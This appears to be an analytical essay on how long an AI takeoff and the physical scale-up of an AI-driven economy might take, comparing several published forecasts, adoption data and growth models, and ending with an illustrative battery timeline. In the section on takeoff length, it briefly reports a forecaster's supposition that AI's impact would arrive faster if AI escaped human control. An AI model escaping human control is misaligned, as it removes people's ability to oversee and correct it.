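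Denain and Rivière (2026) give the most careful estimate of how fast supply could grow in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which examines how long factories take to build and where the parts would come from. According to Binder's summary, makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Starting from IDC's figure of 25,000 in six months, production would have to double every six to eight months for about four years to reach that level. This is slower than the present pace, but faster than the doubling every 10 to 16 months that Denain and Rivière find for established types of robot.

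New power stations also need a connection to the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to selling electricity, compared with less than two in 2008. Building a solar farm takes only a small part of that time, and most of the rest goes on studies, negotiations and line upgrades. AI could do the studies in hours, but companies would still have to make the transformers and agree on who pays for them.

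Local opposition could also slow construction. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A solar installation the size of Sweden would have many more neighbours than any data centre, so it could face opposition from more people.

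Binder expects rules to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because companies would move to the next state or country and the places that let them in would grow rich. The November votes fit this so far, since they covered a tiny part of the United States and a developer can look for another town. But the developer may then have to buy new land and apply for a new grid connection. If that takes a year, the delay hardly matters to an economy whose electricity supply takes four years to double. Binder's solar system could double every 16 days, so the same delay could prevent almost 23 doublings.

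## How long would a takeoff last?

The answer depends on which events mark the start and end of the takeoff. A capabilities takeoff can be over before anything has changed outside the laboratory, while an impact takeoff also includes the time for permits, factories and power lines. Tom Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it in about three years, but that employers would need about ten years to put it to use. Davidson expected AI's impact to come faster if it escaped human control, because its impact would no longer depend on people deciding to adopt it.

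### Timing the AI itself

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He models the speed as the effort going into improvement divided by how hard the system is to improve, and he expected any takeoff to be explosive. A fast takeoff would require improvements that take effect on chips the AI already has, without building anything or training a new model. Training a new model still takes weeks or months, so the moderate case fits present systems better.

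Davidson's 2023 model, which he built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treats computing power as the main constraint. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson guessed that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20 per cent of it. That is four orders of magnitude. With people doing all the research, the largest training run would gain about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives

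4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

A more detailed simulation, still without AI researchers, gave 12 years. When AI also did part of the research and brought in money for bigger training runs, the time fell to 5 years. Davidson then varied the uncertain inputs and got a median of about 3 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Much of that spread comes from the first guess, for which Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In the simple calculation, that range gives 2 to 16 years.

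Two years later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a much faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. By September, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher at 50 times human speed. Together, the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but progress is only about 50 times as fast as before because the company has too few chips for experiments.

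Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the scenario overestimates the speed of progress towards superintelligence by the same proportion as it did for 2025, which nobody can check yet.

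AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's newer simulation, depends mainly on research taste, the skill at choosing experiments that TasteVal measures. Once AI does all the research, better taste produces more progress per experiment, but further progress also gets harder to find. Under the central settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, taste alone isn't enough to keep research accelerating, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Even when they don't, AI can still reach superintelligence through growth in the number of chips. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

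In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecast to include the time needed to train each new model, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also gave a 25 per cent chance that unknown steps, which must happen one after another, would make any takeoff last at least six months. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

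*How to pace the US frontier* contains AI Futures Project's best-known recent figure, a year and a half from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work. That endpoint is short of superintelligence. The group gave the number "for the sake of example" while explaining a proposed safety rule, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same year and a half in an economic model. A company's computing power doubles every six months, and by the end its AI makes research ten times as fast on the same chips. If quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's illustrations, research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The company then does the first half of the research in about 15 months and the second half in three. After a year, an observer could easily conclude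 that the takeoff would be slow.

Several forecasters now expect the takeoff to start earlier because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now think AI will probably become able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. If both happened in 2027, the last part of the takeoff would take only months.

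In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of this change but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If a few months of evidence can move the forecast start of a takeoff by a year or more, estimates of its length are unlikely to be accurate to within a few months.

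### Spacecraft within two years?

In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two of inventing technologies and building more powerful successors.

Cotra makes two other claims that are easy to confuse with this one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the speedup at Anthropic feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That claim is only about AI capabilities. In Wilbin's interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), Cotra sees a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050. This would average about 400 times the ordinary pace, compared with the tenfold speedup Amodei expects in biology.

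Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. It objects to the next step in the argument, that enough excellent workers could build such things in a couple of years. Almost nobody has worked out how hard they are to build.

The spacecraft claim is hard to assess without knowing whether "develop" means designing a craft, testing a tiny probe or launching a large ship. Accelerating a one-gram probe to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much as a one-gigawatt power station produces in 32 hours. A one-tonne craft needs as much energy as the whole world uses in 75 days. Both figures assume no energy is wasted, but real launch systems would waste most of it. A design, or perhaps a test with a tiny probe, might therefore be possible long before anyone could launch a large ship.

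| Forecast | Length | Speed and number of AI workers | Physical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast case | minutes to days | one system improving itself could be enough | none |
| Davidson's model (Open Philanthropy) | about 3 years | as many copies as the available chips can run | limited chip supply, but no lag in putting AI to use |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | under a year | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed | too few chips for experiments |
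| Example of a full-speed takeoff (AI Futures Project) | 1.5 years | not specified | not specified |
| Cotra's claim (quoted by Epoch AI) | a year or two | a vast population, at no stated speed | not estimated |

### How quickly people adopt it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that the decisive limit is how quickly people, companies and institutions change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting a small effect. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw little gain in productivity from electricity until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor,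 rearranged the building and retrained the staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program that the hospital software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that has learned from this will test the next program on its own patients before relying on it, however fast the program runs.

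People have taken up AI quickly, but most still use it for a small part of their work. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 55 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent at a similar stage. But workers used AI during only 5.7 per cent of their working hours. Businesses have been slower to adopt it. About 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau around the start of 2026 that they used AI in any part of their business. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere, but nearly two thirds had not begun to extend it throughout.

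These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they are changing quickly. The share of working hours spent using AI was 4.1 per cent in November 2024, so it was doubling about every 19 months. At that rate it would reach half of all working hours in about five years, not several decades. Growth would probably slow before then, and an hour spent using AI isn't an hour of work replaced. Sales have grown faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. The group also calculated that if the leading AI companies' combined revenue kept growing about fourfold a year, it would equal the whole world economy around the end of 2031. The group admits there is something silly about this projection, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled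 off.

The comparison with electricity would also fail if AI could take over whole jobs. Factory owners had to rearrange their factories around electric motors, but a company could give an AI the same email account, files and instructions as the employee it replaced. New companies could do without human staff from the start. They would still need customers' trust, insurance and regulatory licences, so this objection to the comparison is much stronger for software than for medicine.

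In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for machines that outperform people at every task, but this gap is better evidence of how a question's wording affects people's answers than of how slowly institutions change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the two dates as 2116 and 2047, and explains that the later one requires economic deployment as well as ability. However, participants were asked when machines would be *able* to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and were told to ignore adoption.

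### The hardest task to automate

The bottlenecks that hold back research can also hold back the whole economy, which gives economists a separate reason to expect slower change. "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks that complement one another. As the automated tasks become cheap, most spending goes to the tasks that aren't automated. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". For example, machines made food so cheap that farming now accounts for only a small share of rich economies.

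The limit in such a model can still be very high. Suppose that machines do a share b of tasks without limit, and that everyone they displace moves to the remaining tasks. If b starts at zero and tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output can rise by at most

(1 ÷ (1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ)) times

| Share of tasks automated | Tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0) | Tasks replace each other a little (σ = 0.5) |
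|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Output can therefore rise enormously even if machines can't do a few tasks, but it can't grow without limit until they can do those too. As in research, the pace then depends more on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks than on how much faster they do the ones they already do. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, roughly the historical rate in rich countries. If they take over 10 per cent, it grows by 23 per cent.

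Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the arguments for and against explosive growth in "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023). They asked whether AI could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to around 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the economy would double every 2.6 years. Their main argument in favour is that an economy could produce AI workers the way it produces machines. Doubling the workers, machines and other inputs roughly doubles output. If some of the extra workers do research, technology also improves, so output more than doubles and allows an even larger expansion. Human populations don't grow this way, because people in rich countries don't have more children when output rises.

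Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The main remaining uncertainties were the size of the regulatory response and the physical bottlenecks.

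Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) makes the physical objection more bluntly. It argues that robots need factories, factories need materials, and the mines and lorries that supply them would need more robots, so the whole economy would have to change, which would take decades at best. The article is right about the chain of suppliers, but it doesn't calculate how long the chain would take to grow. In Binder's model, which does, a fully automated economy doubles in about a year. Reaching full automation or getting permission to build could still take decades.

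### Would competition shorten the delays?

A company that takes ten years to adopt a cheaper way of working may not survive if a rival takes two. Competition therefore gives businesses a reason to adopt AI faster than factories adopted electric motors. Competition helps least where the delay is physical, since competing drug companies must all wait to see how patients respond in their trials.

Companies that rush can also lose ground to more careful rivals. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while Waymo, a more cautious competitor, kept expanding.

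Competition among AI companies may widen the gap between capabilities and impact. Kokotajlo complains in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the companies are automating their own jobs first instead of everyone else's. A company in a close race may prefer to use its chips for research rather than for serving customers. People outside the company would then see little change until much better AI suddenly arrived. Secrecy makes this gap harder to notice. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the assessment of its progress to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

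Rivalry between states limits how long one government can slow a takeoff on its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. If the American companies stopped, Chinese ones would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from copying American methods and learning from the output of American models. Gan therefore assumes a government could delay a takeoff by up to a year, which would extend an 18-month takeoff to at most 30 months.

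Governments that acted together could delay superintelligence much longer. Kokotajlo's group proposes an agreement between the United States and China that would put it off until 2040, though the group gives such an agreement only a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Even in this slower scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that society would change much less than AI systems thinking at 100 times human speed might suggest, because people would still think at their usual pace. He expects the pace of change to fall between the human and AI speeds, since everyone would have fast AI advisers.

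### A timetable for one battery

Growth rates can't show when a particular invention will arrive. Epoch AI proposed a more direct method in July 2026:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as its ability, speed and number of copies.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Engineers have sometimes done the first part of this well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make the point and that the failures might look much worse. It also responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, arguing that if a billion AI systems as good as human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could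 too. This argument can't show what a superintelligence would be unable to do, because a task too hard for the expert-level systems might still be possible for smarter ones.

Suppose the technology is a new battery for storing solar power overnight, and we measure the time from the first idea until a new factory can start selling it. The AI engineers are as good as human ones but no better, and people do the physical work with ordinary machines. The numbers below are in months and are invented to illustrate the method.

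| Stage | Human speed | Part spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 | 18 | 0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Experiments | 36 | 12 | 24.12 | 24.00 |
| Construction | 30 | 6 | 24.06 | 24.00 |
| Approval | 12 | 6 | 6.06 | 6.00 |
| Total | 96 | 42 | 54.42 | 54.00 |

Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the project from eight years to about four and a half. Another hundredfold increase saves only 13 days.

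Changing the plan saves much more time. Suppose the 24 months of physical experiments consist of four six-month rounds of charging and discharging test cells. If better choices make two rounds unnecessary, the total falls to 42 months. If the company also starts building the factory after the first round, and finishes the tests and the approval during construction, the total falls to 30 months. If robots working day and night then halve the construction time, the battery is ready in 18 months, about five times as fast as at human speed. Building the factory even faster would not make the battery ready any sooner, because the second round of tests and the approval together also take 12 months.

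Only some of these savings need better AI. Choosing the right experiments takes skill, and halving the construction time takes capable robots, but building the factory early mainly takes an investor willing to lose the money if the battery fails its second round of tests. The totals depend on the starting numbers. With ten rounds of tests instead of four, the experiments would take more than twice as long.

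The battery example also helps show what Cotra's timetable would require. If a spacecraft needed three new industries, each built with products of the last, and each took 18 months, they would take four and a half years. To fit them into two years, each would have to take eight months. That might be possible if superhuman AI needed fewer tests and each industry made the next one quicker to build. Estimating the time for the spacecraft would require knowing how many new industries it needs, how many rounds of tests each requires, and which of them can overlap.
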